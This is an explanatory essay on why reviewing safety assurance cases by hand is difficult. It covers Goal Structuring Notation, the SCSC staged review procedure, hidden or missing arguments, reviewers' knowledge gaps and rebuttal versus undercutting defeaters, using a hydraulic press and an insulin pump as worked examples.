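# Why manual review of safety assurance cases is hard

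## Assurance cases and who reviews them

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a defined use. Engineers call an assurance case for safety a safety case, and security cases and reliability cases have the same structure. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to the aftermath of several industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Companies now write safety cases for railways, cars, nuclear plants, aircraft, medical devices, oil and gas installations and military equipment.

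Someone other than the author then has to decide whether the assurance case is good enough, mostly by reading it. Reviewers report that this reading is hard, partly for reasons separate from the difficulty of the engineering.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a father hangs a swing from an apple tree, and a neighbour asks whether her children can use it. His claim is that the swing is safe for children up to 40 kilograms. His evidence is that he sat on it for ten minutes, at 80 kilograms, and measured two metres to the nearest wall. These facts bear on safety only when he adds an argument, which is the reasoning that connects them to the claim. His argument is that a swing hurts a child if something breaks or if the child hits something, and he has checked for both.

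The neighbour can now review his reasoning, which is a very small safety case, instead of taking his word for it. She may notice that a child in full swing pulls on the rope with more than the child's own weight, so a man sitting still is a weaker test than it sounds. Or she may ask whether the branch is rotten inside.

The formal definitions mostly add precision. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, defines an assurance case as a reasoned argument that a system will work as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". Within those limits, the father has claimed nothing about adults, or about the rope after three winters. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible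 and valid", so the author is responsible, at least on paper, for making it readable.

Most of these arguments are inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim likely but doesn't prove it. A person has to judge whether ten minutes on the swing was enough, because no calculation can settle it. This is the main reason cases need reviewers as well as arithmetic checks.

### The diagrams, and the prose

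Many authors draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a set of shapes and arrows. A reader will meet five elements again and again:

- A *goal* is a claim, in a rectangle.
- A *strategy*, in a parallelogram, describes the reasoning that leads from a goal to the smaller goals beneath it.
- A *solution*, in a circle, points to an item of evidence.
- *Context* supplies what a reader needs in order to understand a goal or strategy, such as the definition of a term or a description of where the system will operate.
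- An *assumption*, in an oval marked with an A, is a statement that the argument relies on without supporting it.

Hawkins builds a small example for an insulin pump. The top goal is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use". Three context elements define its terms: a design document specifies the pump, a user's guide specifies what counts as routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The strategy is to address the hazards one at a time. A hazard log lists three (blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, infection), and each gets its own lower goal. Each lower goal needs its own support, so the author keeps dividing until a goal is small enough for a test report or an analysis to support it directly.

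A template for software safety arguments from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group includes the assumption "All system hazards have been correctly identified". If the pump had a fourth hazard that nobody had entered in the log, this assumption would be false, and the top goal could be false even if all three lower goals were true. When the diagram shows the assumption in an oval, a reviewer can see it and ask who checked it. A case that depends on the same assumption without stating it contains what reviewers call an implicit argument, and its diagram has no oval to prompt that question.

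Many real assurance cases have no diagram, or have one only for the top few levels. Rushby (2017), a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, describes industrial assurance cases as "usually free-form", and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) confirms that the field has no single agreed structure, format or notation. Much of the reasoning is therefore in ordinary prose. *Security Assurance Cases*, a presentation by the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, warns that it is easy to find natural-language cases whose reasoning is quite difficult to follow. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), a paper about using large language models to review cases, attributes this difficulty to unclear English, ambiguity, and cross-references that interrupt the argument.

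### Who writes, who reviews, and what acceptance decides

The organisation that develops or operates the system normally prepares the case, and its own staff are the first reviewers. The standard calls for these reviewers to be either colleagues who kept some distance from the writing or people who can put themselves in the position of whoever must accept the case. It also notes that the people who know a system best are often the hardest to convince that it is sound. This is a point in favour of self-review, and it also suggests a weakness of outside review, since outside reviewers are more independent but have less of the knowledge that made the insiders doubtful.

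An independent assessor outside the organisation, a person or body that did not help develop the system, may be appointed to judge the case. Spriggs (2019) wrote *Sufficient Assurance?* for these assessors ("independent eyes"), the customer and the customer's regulator. In regulated industries, a certification body or regulator usually makes the final decision. Lord Cullen, who investigated the Piper Alpha accident, held, though, that a company should write a safety case primarily to assure itself that its operations are safe, and only secondarily to demonstrate this to a regulator. The passage appears in *Safety Case*, an air traffic guidance page.

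Acceptance is a decision to go ahead with something. In its guidance, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group lists the decisions a case should inform over a system's life, including whether the basic safety concept is sound, whether to deploy, whether the system needs changes, whether more evidence is needed, and when to retire the system. The company's own management, the customer and the regulator may each accept a case separately. Each acceptance means that the party has concluded the argument is strong enough to act on, which falls short of finding that the top claim is true.

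Reviewers may promise even less before that final decision. The standard recommends showing unfinished cases to the accepting party early, but it acknowledges that this party often cannot confirm that an interim conclusion is acceptable. The developer can hope for a "non-negative" response, meaning that the case as it stands contains no serious flaws in reasoning or weaknesses in evidence. Yu and colleagues use almost the same words to describe the test a certification authority applies to acceptance itself. Such a response gives a developer modest reassurance halfway through a project, but it is a rather weak basis for letting an aircraft fly.

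### How big a case can be

Yu and colleagues report that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. They take these figures from Maksimov, Kokaly and Chechik's *A Survey of Tool-supported Assurance Case Assessment Techniques* (2020), which examines ten software tools for assessing assurance cases and identifies the size and complexity of the cases as an obstacle to evaluating them. This is a single example and should not be treated as an average. At ten minutes a page, which is not slow for technical argument, reading 500 pages takes about 83 hours, or two full working weeks, not counting the supporting documents.

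The material behind a case can be larger still. *Safety Evidence Traceability*, by Nair, de la Vara and colleagues, puts the number of artefacts that might serve as evidence for a large system in the thousands. An artefact is any product of the engineering work, such as a specification or a test record.

Because nobody can take in all this at once, authors commonly write a summary, called the assurance case report (or safety case report), which outlines the argument and directs readers to the full material. This helps, but it means reviewers first see the argument in a condensed form written by the people making it. Page counts also don't reflect the circumstances in which people produce these files. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose doctoral thesis supplied the standard's method for building GSN diagrams, describes safety cases in lecture slides as "large, complex, technical and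 political documents" (Kelly, 2011).

### Three difficulties, as practitioners state them

The GSN standard has only two short paragraphs on the problems that reviewers commonly face. Both paragraphs are in the part that gives guidance, not the part that defines the notation.

Reviewers must identify a safety argument before they can assess it, and people who regularly review and accept assurance cases report difficulty making out the argument's elements and structure. Too often, they must perform what has become known as "industrial archaeology" to uncover the arguments and evidence. For example, a reviewer may have a hazard log, some test reports and a long system description, and have to reconstruct from them why anybody thought the system was safe.

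According to the standard, the struggle to find the argument can often lead to rounds of comments that are mainly about how the case presents its argument, and less about the argument's structure or content. This causal claim could be tested: if writers set out their arguments clearly, comments about layout and wording should become a smaller share of the total. A reviewer who cannot tell which evidence belongs to which claim has good reason to ask for a clearer document before commenting on the engineering, but that round of review then passes without anyone examining the reasoning.

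Even when the argument is explicit, reviewers usually know less about the system than the author does, and authors easily forget this. They skip steps that seem obvious to them, or use acronyms and system concepts that an outsider has never met. Elsewhere, the standard gives an example of a skipped step in an argument about an industrial press. The top goal is that the press is acceptably safe to operate in a particular plant. Its only direct support is the statement that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts. An engineer on the project sees the connection at once, but anyone else needs to be told that the drive machinery could trap an operator's hands and that the cage is there to prevent it. Once the author writes that step down, a reviewer can also ask whether the press could injure someone in other ways.

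### Where the three difficulties come from

Statements like these gain authority as other writers repeat them, so their sources are worth tracing. For the difficulties, Yu and colleagues cite the GSN standard and Kelly's *Reviewing Assurance Arguments* (2007). Kelly presented that paper in Edinburgh at the *Workshop on Assurance Cases for Security*, part of DSN, an annual conference on dependable computing. The standard's opening declaration credits the paper for the staged review procedure that follows the two paragraphs on difficulties, but gives no credit for those paragraphs. The declaration in the previous version, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018), is worded the same way.

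The two citations are closer to one source than to two independent ones, because Kelly is also among the contributors listed in the standard, along with people from companies such as BAE Systems and Thales and from the Ministry of Defence. The standard came out of a consensus process among users of the notation, which is a respectable origin, since many of them have presumably sat through a good number of reviews. But the text doesn't give the number of reviewers asked or the number of comments, and it names no case in which the trouble arose. Read strictly, the phrase about what regular reviewers report covers only the difficulty of finding the argument. The sentences on presentation and on the knowledge gap are the text's own assertions, hedged with words such as "can often" and "usually".

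The claim had also changed slightly by 2025. The standard describes rounds of *comments* mainly about presentation, while Yu and colleagues write that industrial archaeology may drive reviewers to perform "superficial" rounds of *reviews*. This is a harsher criticism, because a comment about layout can come from a reviewer who has worked hard and got nowhere, whereas a superficial review is one in which the reviewer did not look properly. The standard uses "superficial" nearby, but to describe *arguments* whose authors have drawn diagrams with the right shapes and no valid reasoning in them. Yu and colleagues reasonably add that the archaeology is worst in cases of several hundred pages, a point about size that the standard's two paragraphs do not make.

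These claims therefore trace back to practitioners' experience, and none of the sources along the way measured anything. That experience is decent evidence that the difficulties occur, because people who review cases for a living would know. It is poor evidence of how often they occur, and even poorer evidence of whether they let unsafe systems through, which matters most. Someone who remembers a review as "all about formatting" may have forgotten thirty useful comments and remembered only the three that were irritating.

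Other kinds of evidence can be more informative, though each has a weakness. Sorting comments from real reviews would show what share concerned presentation, if companies were willing to release them. Experimenters can plant a flaw in a case and count how many readers find it, but the case is usually far smaller and tidier than the air traffic one. Independent readers can search a published case for problems its reviewers missed, but they don't know what those reviewers said in private. Accident investigators can trace a death to a failed review, but they have no reason to examine the reviews that worked.

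## Finding the argument before judging it

Practitioners say that reviewers struggle to find the argument in an assurance case and then end up commenting on how it looks. Going through the work step by step makes it easier to see why this could happen. Reviewers have had less help than authors: Spriggs pointed out that earlier events of the Safety-Critical Systems Club had covered how to present assurance, and how not to, but never how to receive it. There is, however, a staged procedure for reviewers in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). It has five steps:

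1. *Comprehension.* The reviewer identifies the main claims, reasoning, assumptions, context and evidence.
2. *Well-formedness.* She looks for faults in the structure, such as claims with nothing beneath them.
3. *Expressive sufficiency.* She decides whether the author has explained enough for her to understand the argument fully.
4. *Criticism and defeat.* She asks whether the premises, taken together, are strong enough to support the conclusion.
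5. *Audit of the evidence.* She opens the cited documents and checks that they exist and support the claims.

The diagram of the procedure shows only steps 1 to 4. The text introduces "at least" four steps, then adds the audit under its own heading. A reviewer who worked only from the diagram could miss the audit and approve a case without opening any test reports.

SCSC puts the steps in this order for two reasons. Reviewers can't check an argument's structure until they have worked out what the argument is, and the later steps take more thought and more knowledge of the field.

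### Two boxes and an arrow

The standard's example of an industrial press with a safety cage shows how quickly a reviewer can get stuck. Suppose the reviewer receives a folder containing an inspection report and a diagram with only two boxes: the claim that the press is acceptably safe and, beneath it, the claim about the cage.

SCSC expects the comprehension step to take minimal effort when the author has used GSN. The reviewer mostly checks that the author has used the shapes properly, for example that strategy boxes contain reasoning and not claims. The step also weeds out superficial arguments, which have the shapes without the reasoning. Ruth finds two goals and an arrow, all correctly drawn. She understands every word but can't tell why anyone thinks the press is safe.

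She also no longer has a definition of "acceptably safe". In the insulin pump example, Hawkins defines the equivalent phrase in a context box, but SCSC lets an author leave it undefined at the top, on the grounds that the supporting argument will show what it means. That works when there is a supporting argument, but here the only support is the cage, so the phrase means only that there is a cage.

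Comprehension therefore needs an argument on the page, and it stops where there isn't one. Ruth now has to do industrial archaeology on the inspection report and whatever else she can get. (Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who investigated the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, listed "archaeological documentary exercises" among the faults of military safety cases.)

The reasoning Ruth is looking for may not exist. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) describes what some engineers call an "implicit safety case". The developers follow an established process and produce test results, analyses and inspection reports, but nobody records why these documents matter for this particular system. The reasons exist only in people's heads, where reviewers can't see them. Diemert and Weber concede in a footnote that the term contradicts itself, because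 a safety case is by definition a documented argument. Ruth can't tell from her folder whether the press's engineers have an excellent reason for thinking that a cage is enough or never asked themselves the question.

### Rebuilding the argument

SCSC's fuller version of the press argument shows how much the two boxes leave out. Directly under the top claim is a strategy, which is to address all the identified operating hazards. There are three:

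- The plunger could trap an operator's hands.
- The drive machinery could trap an operator's hands.
- The drive machinery could trap an operator's upper body.

The cage appears under the second hazard, alongside a claim that the press will halt safely if someone tampers with the cage. SCSC marks that claim as needing more explanation. Below the cage is a claim that the design provides adequate protection features, and the inspection report supports it.

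Ruth would probably want to add some assumptions even to this version. Somebody must have looked for hazards properly, or the list of three means little. The openings in the cage must be too small for a hand. And the cage on the factory floor must be the one the inspector saw.

Ruth doesn't have the fuller version, so she must work upwards from the evidence. SCSC describes a method for doing this, intended for authors who have a lot of analysis but no argument. They take an item of evidence, ask what property of the system it demonstrates, and write that down as a low-level claim. They then look for higher claims that the low-level ones could support together, and describe the reasoning that connects them. Finally, they add context, check back down the structure, and join the result to the top claim.

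Suppose the inspection report records that on 3 March an inspector found the cage in place and firmly bolted. Ruth's lowest claim is then only that the cage was in place on 3 March. The next claim up might be that operators cannot reach the drive machinery while it is running, which requires the size of the openings and some account of what happens when a person unbolts a panel. Above that is the claim that the hazard from the drive machinery has been dealt with, and above that, the claim that every identified hazard has been dealt with. Each time she adds a higher claim, she has to check whether the claims beneath it are enough to support it. They aren't enough for the last claim, because nothing in the folder concerns the plunger, presumably the part of a press that most people would worry about first.

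SCSC warns that working upwards takes considerable skill and intuition, and recommends it only for people with experience building GSN arguments. An author working this way can at least ask the designer what the cage is for.

### Two reviewers, two arguments

A second reviewer, Owen, could read the same two boxes differently. In SCSC's full version, another strand of the argument is that the press complies with all applicable standards and regulations, including the UK regulations on work equipment and IEC 61508, an international standard that covers the press's programmable electronics. Owen supposes that some regulation requires a guard around drive machinery and that the cage is there to comply with it.

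Ruth will ask for the list of hazards. Owen will ask which regulations apply and whether the inspector checked the cage against them. Both reconstructions fit the document, and nothing in it shows which one the author intended. The missing plunger is an obvious gap in Ruth's version, but Owen will find it only if one of his regulations covers plungers and he asks for proof of compliance.

Reviewers can be tempted to fill gaps in the developer's argument charitably. Ruth may think that any sensible manufacturer would make the operator press two buttons at once, one with each hand, so that neither hand can be under the plunger. If she writes this into her reconstruction and moves on, she has approved an argument that the developer never made, about a feature that the press may not have. She is also no longer independent of the argument, because she supplied the missing half.

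Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, faced this problem when they reconstructed the argument in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology. The standard requires many kinds of evidence and describes what the evidence is for, and Graydon and Kelly turned this into an explicit argument that a conforming product is secure enough. To preserve the text's faults, they used the original wording as far as practical, especially where it was confusing, and left gaps in their diagram where the text skipped a step. They then criticised the argument and checked every problem they found against the text, to see whether the fault was in the standard or in their reconstruction.

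They found 121 issues with this use of the standard, from vague wording to a failure to require evidence that would have substantially increased confidence. Because reconstructing the argument involved guesswork, they also set a scale for judging how well it worked. They would rate performance as excellent if fewer than 10 per cent of the issues came from mistakes in reconstruction, and reconstruction as infeasible if more than 90 per cent did. They judged the method feasible, which on that scale means only that such mistakes caused no more than 90 per cent of the issues. The total counts a vague phrase and a missing class of evidence as one issue each, so it is a poor guide to how serious the problems were.

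The same discipline applies to assurance cases, though they differ from standards. Ruth should draw the press argument with the gap still in it and ask the author about it, even if she is fairly sure she could fill it herself.

### Where the reasoning goes missing

Jumping straight from the cage to the conclusion that the press is safe is the simplest way to leave out reasoning. SCSC compares it to a mathematician not showing the working. Authors also jump from a claim straight to a document. In another example from the standard, the only support for the claim that a plant has met a requirement for "defence in depth" (several layers of protection) is an item labelled "Plant design". The remedy in both cases is to add intermediate claims.

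Holloway and Wasson (2021), in *A Primer on Argument Assessment*, require authors to write out the reasoning as a separate item. They consider the argument that Joe is an excellent baseball player because he plays on an excellent team. A reader can miss the flaw in ordinary prose. Their notation has a line where the author must state the reasoning that leads from the team to Joe, and it is hard to think of anything to put there except the name of the fallacy. The argument about the press has the same problem. To get from "a cage surrounds the drive machinery" to "the press is acceptably safe", the author would have to state that nothing else on the press can hurt anyone, which few engineers would be willing to sign.

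Some projects have the opposite problem, with plenty of evidence but no claims for it to support. SCSC calls this "evidence without argument" and describes developers giving certification authorities collections of safety reports without coherently explaining what the reports are meant to show. In *"Evidence" Under a Magnifying Glass*, Graydon and Holloway (2015) also found that people use the word "evidence" for processes of finding things out, the resulting information, and documents. If Ruth objects to "the inspection", she may mean that the inspector looked at the wrong things, but the author may think she means the report and send a tidier copy. Graydon and Holloway add that an author could replace any item of evidence with further argument, and that theories of informal argument give no clear guidance on when to stop arguing and cite evidence.

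Authors also hide claims by crowding them together, which SCSC calls the "essay in the box". Suppose the press's lower box contained this sentence: "The press has an interlocked cage built to the relevant standards, and trained operators have used it for six years without injury." The sentence reads easily, but it makes at least four claims, about the interlock, the standards, the training and the injury record. Each needs different evidence. If an inspection report sits beneath the box, a reader can easily assume that it supports all four. SCSC's rule is one claim per box, and a second verb is often a sign that the author has broken it.

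References to whole documents cause a similar problem at the bottom of the diagram. SCSC asks authors to cite the exact section that supports a claim, but warns them against listing hundreds of individual tests when "unit test results" would do. Its own press example cites only "Inspection Report" as evidence, without giving a section. This hardly matters if the report is two pages long, but in a 300-page report the reviewer has to guess which passage the author meant and may choose a different one.

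Then there is plain ambiguity. SCSC offers the claim "System functional software requirements development is acceptably safe" and counts at least five correct interpretations. The thing that is acceptably safe could be:

- the functional requirements for the software;
- the functional requirements for the system;
- the system requirements that engineers have allocated to software;
- the interface between the system and the software;
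- the work of developing the requirements.

A test report might support one of these and be irrelevant to the other four. A word can also change meaning between levels of a diagram. If "software" means all the software at the top but only the application software two levels below, the argument no longer covers the operating system, even though no box looks wrong.

Attwood and Kelly (2015), in *Controlled Expression for Assurance Case Development*, report that natural language can obscure claims, their scope and the inferences between them, even when it is combined with a graphical notation, and that supply chains make the problem worse. Hawkins describes a further cause, which has more to do with organisation than wording. Most safety cases mix arguments that the system controls its risks with arguments for trusting those arguments, such as claims about staff competence. The combined argument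 is large and often rambling, and readers struggle to find its core. In the safety case for the press, for example, a page on the inspector's qualifications might separate the discussion of the hazard from the discussion of the cage.

### Checking the form

Once Ruth has some kind of argument in front of her, she can check whether it is well formed. She looks for circular reasoning, unsupported claims, evidence with no obvious role, and disconnected fragments, although an unfinished case may legitimately have some of these. In the case for the press, she immediately finds that the claim about the cage has no evidence and that the inspection report is in the folder but not in the argument.

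This step needs little knowledge of presses, so it is a good candidate for automation. SCSC suggests that tools could do some of the checks, and Yu and colleagues have turned established review criteria into formal rules for a language model to apply. *Informing Assurance Case Review Through a Formal Interpretation of GSN Core Logic* translates part of GSN into formal logic, works out what must be true for an argument to be internally consistent, and derives questions to which a reviewer must be able to answer yes. A consistent argument can still be weak, such as "The press is safe because it has a cage."

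Holloway and Wasson regard checks of this kind as primarily objective, so two assessors should get the same results. They list seven questions, such as whether there is a single conclusion, whether there is a statement of reasoning, and whether each term that needs a definition has one. The answer to that last question depends on the reader, so even the most mechanical part of a review depends a little on who is doing it. For example, their first exercise uses a technical name for a type of syllogism, and they answer that the syntax is proper if the audience has studied categorical logic and improper otherwise.

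A reviewer can't complete this step without a fixed structure to check. If the case is written in prose and Ruth drew the diagram herself, she is partly checking her own diagram rather than the case.

To check expressive sufficiency, Ruth asks whether the author has explained the reasoning between claims and defined the terms the claims depend on. In the press case, she would ask whether "operate" covers clearing a jam, cleaning the machine or changing a belt as well as stamping metal. SCSC doesn't want authors to define commonplace terms that they and their readers both understand, so Ruth needs some sense of how other people might read the words. She also needs an author who answers questions. SCSC accepts that she may have to demand more context before she can review any further, so she often ends this step waiting for the author.

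### Six tests of sufficiency

Only at the fourth step does Ruth reach the question that most outsiders think a safety review is about, which is whether the argument is good enough. SCSC offers six tests. Here they are with examples from the press, supposing that the author has now supplied a full argument:

- *Coverage* is how much of the conclusion the argument and evidence reach. The conclusion concerns all the hazards, and the evidence covers the drive machinery but not the plunger.
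- *Dependency* is about whether separate strands are really independent. The inspection report and a certificate of compliance look like two sources, but both rely on the same drawing of the press, and the drawing omits a belt.
- *Definition* concerns limits that are too tight or too loose. A claim that the press is safe as long as it never jams may be true and still be useless to the factory. SCSC's own example is a system that is safe on Tuesdays.
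- *Directness* is how closely the evidence bears on the claim. A certificate that the fitter took a course on machine guards is indirect evidence about this particular guard.
- *Relevance* is whether the evidence is about the right thing at all. The inspection took place before the factory replaced the motor with a larger one, and the cage had to move to make room.
- *Robustness* is how well the argument would survive a small change in the evidence. Suppose the openings in the cage must be under 12 millimetres and the inspector measured 11.9.

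For the last test, SCSC notes that a narrow pass on a pessimistic assessment may be more persuasive than a comfortable pass on an optimistic one. If the inspector measured 11.9 while pulling the mesh apart as hard as possible, Ruth should find that more reassuring than a colleague's estimate of 9 from across the room.

These tests help a reviewer say what is wrong. SCSC recommends comments such as "lack of coverage" over "insufficient argument", because the author can act on a specific comment. The tests don't tell her how much coverage or directness is enough. That depends on how confident the decision-maker has to be, which Holloway and Wasson make an explicit question. They compare the standards of proof in American courts, where an argument strong enough to win a civil claim may be too weak for a criminal conviction. If nobody has told Ruth and Owen which standard applies to the press,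 they could agree on all six tests and still disagree about whether to approve it.

This step also needs engineering knowledge. Ruth can spot the missing plunger only if she knows that presses have plungers and that plungers can crush hands. An unclear case can also stop her, and SCSC warns that an argument that looks weak at this stage may just be badly expressed.

### Opening the folder

For the audit, Ruth returns to the inspection report. She has to confirm that it exists and supports the claim above it. SCSC's example is a claim that the hazard log shows every hazard as closed, which a reviewer can test by reading the log.

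She also has to decide how far to trust what she reads. SCSC suggests checking how many mistakes the evidence contains, whether competent people produced and reviewed it, and whether anyone has shown that any software tools used to produce it are reliable. If the inspector got the press's serial number wrong, Ruth has some reason to doubt the measurements too. SCSC also includes in this step a search for facts the case leaves out that may rebut a claim or undercut the reasoning behind it.

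The practical obstacle is access to the material an assurance case refers to. In *ACCESS*, a paper on building assurance cases around engineering models, Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) stress that an assurance case is not self-contained. To evaluate one, people have to trace each reference to a requirement, design or analysis stored elsewhere, often in a different tool and format, and then check that too. They describe this process as often informal, manual and error-prone. They trace part of the trouble to the days when authors drew GSN diagrams on paper and referred to other paper documents by name. This is a minor nuisance for the press, but the air traffic control case mentioned earlier referred to nearly 400 supporting documents.

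The audit comes last in the procedure, which makes sense if the argument is explicit, because a reviewer should know what a report is meant to prove before reading it. Industrial archaeology reverses the order. Ruth had to read the inspection report first to find out what the argument might be. She was hoping to find support for something, which made her less likely to notice that the report is out of date, so she should read it again.

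### Why the comments end up being about presentation

If Ruth gets stuck at the third step, she can honestly ask what "operate" includes, how the cage makes the press safe, and which part of the report the author means. These comments all look editorial, and none criticises the engineering, because she hasn't reached it yet. SCSC refers to this mechanism when it links the struggle to find arguments with rounds of comments about presentation. It is unavoidable because a reviewer has to find an argument before judging it.

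Reviewers may also comment on presentation because those comments are easier to write. Anyone can spot an undefined acronym, but showing that two pieces of evidence rely on the same flawed drawing takes knowledge and effort. A tired reviewer who has three days and must return comments will tend to write the easy ones, even if nothing prevented them from starting on the harder ones. SCSC doesn't make this argument, but it is at least as plausible as the explanation that reviewers can't find the argument in the case. If that explanation is right, clearer cases should solve most of the problem, but if reviewers are choosing the easier comments, even a very clear case will still get comments on details such as fonts.

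Some comments from the first three steps identify serious faults, though, such as a circular argument or an unsupported claim. Unclear wording can also be a safety defect. SCSC gives the example of a requirement that a warning light "shall flash momentarily". A British reader expects one short flash, but an American may expect the light to flash in a moment. If one of them writes the software and the other writes the operating manual, somebody may miss a warning. Ruth's question about "operate" also looks like copy-editing, but it prompts the author to explain that fitters clear jams with the cage off and the motor running.

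SCSC also tells reviewers to stop early when information missing at one step is likely to cause trouble in later ones. A first round that produces only requests for clarification may therefore mean the procedure is working as intended. Attacking an argument that the author didn't mean to make wastes the reviewers' expertise and effort.

Holloway and Wasson's version of this rule is more precise, and in one respect better. The assessor may correct a minor flaw, such as "Testing must reveal no errors" in place of "Testing reveals no errors", and continue. If the flaw is serious, for example if the author gives no reasoning at all, the assessor should return the argument and wait. They also split a large argument into single steps and assess each one separately, provisionally accepting any premise that has its own argument elsewhere. A reviewer can then send back the unclear argument about the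 cage and still examine the electronics, so one flawed part no longer delays the whole review. They don't claim that anyone has yet used the method in this form on a real project.

A reasonable test for a presentation comment is whether the reviewer can name a conclusion she cannot reach without an answer. Ruth cannot tell whether the cage protects the fitters until she knows what "operate" covers, so her comment passes. A request for consistent heading styles doesn't. Comments that fail do little harm by themselves, and a reviewer may as well mention the headings. But they displace substantive comments when they use up the reviewer's time, or when she leaves branches unexamined that were clear enough to criticise. The problem is worst when a project measures a review by the number of comments it has closed. The reviewer raises forty points about wording, the author fixes all forty, and a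 second round confirms the fixes. The review then looks thorough on record, although nobody carried out the fourth step.

An author can also treat a substantive problem as a wording problem, even when the reviewer has reported it correctly. Suppose Ruth reports a lack of coverage because the argument claims to deal with all hazards but omits the plunger. The author changes "all hazards" to "all drive machinery hazards" and marks the comment as closed. SCSC allows authors to weaken a claim when they can't find the evidence for it, but requires them to revisit every higher claim that depended on the stronger wording. If the author edits only the one box, the top claim is still that the press is acceptably safe to operate, even though the plunger has no guard.

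## What a reviewer who knows less than the developer can miss

Ruth knew that presses have plungers, so she noticed that the press argument left the plunger out. Suppose her next case is for the insulin pump in Hawkins's example, and she knows nothing about pumps or diabetes. She may lack three things, which need different remedies: the vocabulary and design facts that the author takes for granted, general knowledge of how pumps and patients behave, and information that the developer has but the case leaves out.

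### What asking can fix

If the case says that the pump "alarms on occlusion", Ruth can see that she doesn't understand the phrase, so she asks, and the author explains that an occlusion is a blockage in the tube. She can also notice and ask about a missing design fact, such as where the alarm gets its power. Such gaps are common. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, by Kelly and John McDermid, reports that in many safety cases the context is often assumed knowledge and the assumptions implicit. The paper is about people who have to update a case after the system changes, so an author's shorthand can cause trouble inside the company too.

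Missing domain knowledge is harder to deal with, because Ruth may understand every word and still not realise she needs to ask a question. Yuan and Kelly (2011), in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, describe a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm in September 1993. Braking systems are dangerous if they deploy in the air, so a safety feature held them back until both wheels were on the ground. The aircraft tilted in the crosswind and landed on one wheel, so its brakes did not work for about nine seconds. It ran off the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire. A reviewer who did not think about crosswinds could find a clear description of that feature reassuring.

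Yuan and Kelly offer reviewers some help with this. They describe ten common types of safety argument and attach critical questions to each. If the developer argues from past data that a failure is improbable, for example, a reviewer should ask:

- whether the source of the data is credible;
- whether it agrees with other sources;
- whether the number really justifies the word "improbable";
- whether the past is a good guide to the future here;
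- whether anyone has modified the system since.

Ruth can ask all five questions without knowing anything about pumps, but she needs someone who can answer them. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft classed fuel leakage as improbable based on in-service data, while maintenance staff estimated that the fuel couplings leaked far more often than the data suggested. Yuan and Kelly think that asking the critical questions might have prevented the accident, but that depends on who was asked. An author of the safety case who had never spoken to the maintenance staff could have honestly replied that he knew of no conflicting source.

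A reviewer can miss information that the case omits. Ruth only asks for explanations of things in the document. She can ask what "routine use" means, get an excellent answer, and never hear about four patients whose skin reacted to the pump. The developer might be hiding the complaints or might think them irrelevant, or the safety team might not know that another department has them. It would be better to ask directly for all reports of harm, but the answer would still depend on the developer's honesty and filing. To check it, she needs to see the complaints herself or talk to the people who handle them. A reviewer's terms of access are therefore important, including for outsiders who review AI developers' safety arguments.

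### Rebuttal and undercutting

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a reasoning step or an item of evidence. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group describes two ways a reviewer can use their own knowledge to challenge an argument.

A *rebuttal* supports the opposite of a claim. If the case claims that "Failure Mode X has never occurred", a report of an incident where it occurred is a rebuttal. The report contradicts the conclusion directly, so Ruth doesn't have to find a mistake in the developer's reasoning.

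An *undercutting* fact breaks the step from the premises to the conclusion. In SCSC's example, someone concludes that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the vehicle is travelling at 80 mph, but the vehicle turns out to be on a private road. It is still doing 80, but that no longer shows that the driver is breaking the limit. In the pump case, the developer might argue that the list of hazards is complete because the team held a careful session to identify them. If no doctor or nurse attended, that fact undercuts the argument, though it doesn't show that a hazard is missing.

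In both of SCSC's examples, the decisive fact comes from outside the argument. A reviewer can't tell from the two sentences about the speeding driver what kind of road it was. SCSC says that a reviewer needs extensive domain knowledge to realise that something is missing or that the evidence has another valid interpretation, and even more to decide which interpretation is the most persuasive. It calls considering counter-evidence one of the most difficult parts of developing an assurance argument because the task is open-ended.

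The pump shows how far outside the document a reviewer may have to look. Hawkins's deliberately simple hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Yuan and Kelly use a software engineering textbook's list of eight hazards for an insulin pump. Some, such as an overdose or a flat battery, could reasonably come under Hawkins's three. But the list also includes parts of the machine breaking off in the body, electrical interference with other medical equipment, and allergic reactions. Ruth could have found these three possible rebuttals in a library, but nothing in the case would have led her to look there.

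(The words themselves can cause confusion. In its later guidance on drawing challenges in a diagram, SCSC uses "rebuttal" for a counter-argument with its own support and "undercutting" for a contrary fact cited directly as evidence. An incident report attached straight to the claim about Failure Mode X is therefore a rebuttal in one part of the standard and undercutting in another. SCSC acknowledges the inconsistency and says the next version will resolve it. The meanings here are those in the review guidance.)

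Sources disagree about how far to pursue undercutting facts. SCSC points out that, in theory, someone can always find another undercutting fact for an inductive argument, so reviewers should use judgement rather than seek a proof they can't attain. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, wants authors to go further. For example, when a reviewer thinks of the private road, the author should add a premise that the vehicle is on a public road with a limit below 80 mph, and keep adding premises until the lower claims, if true, guarantee the higher one. The only remaining doubt is then whether the evidence establishes the lowest claims.

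Rushby concedes that such arguments may be very difficult to construct, and that an exception nobody has thought of could still defeat them. He calls the author's confidence "hubris", philosophically speaking, but thinks a definite statement provokes better review. He has a good point for a reviewer like Ruth, who can check "public road" once it is written down, without having to think of private roads herself.

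### Leveson's criticism

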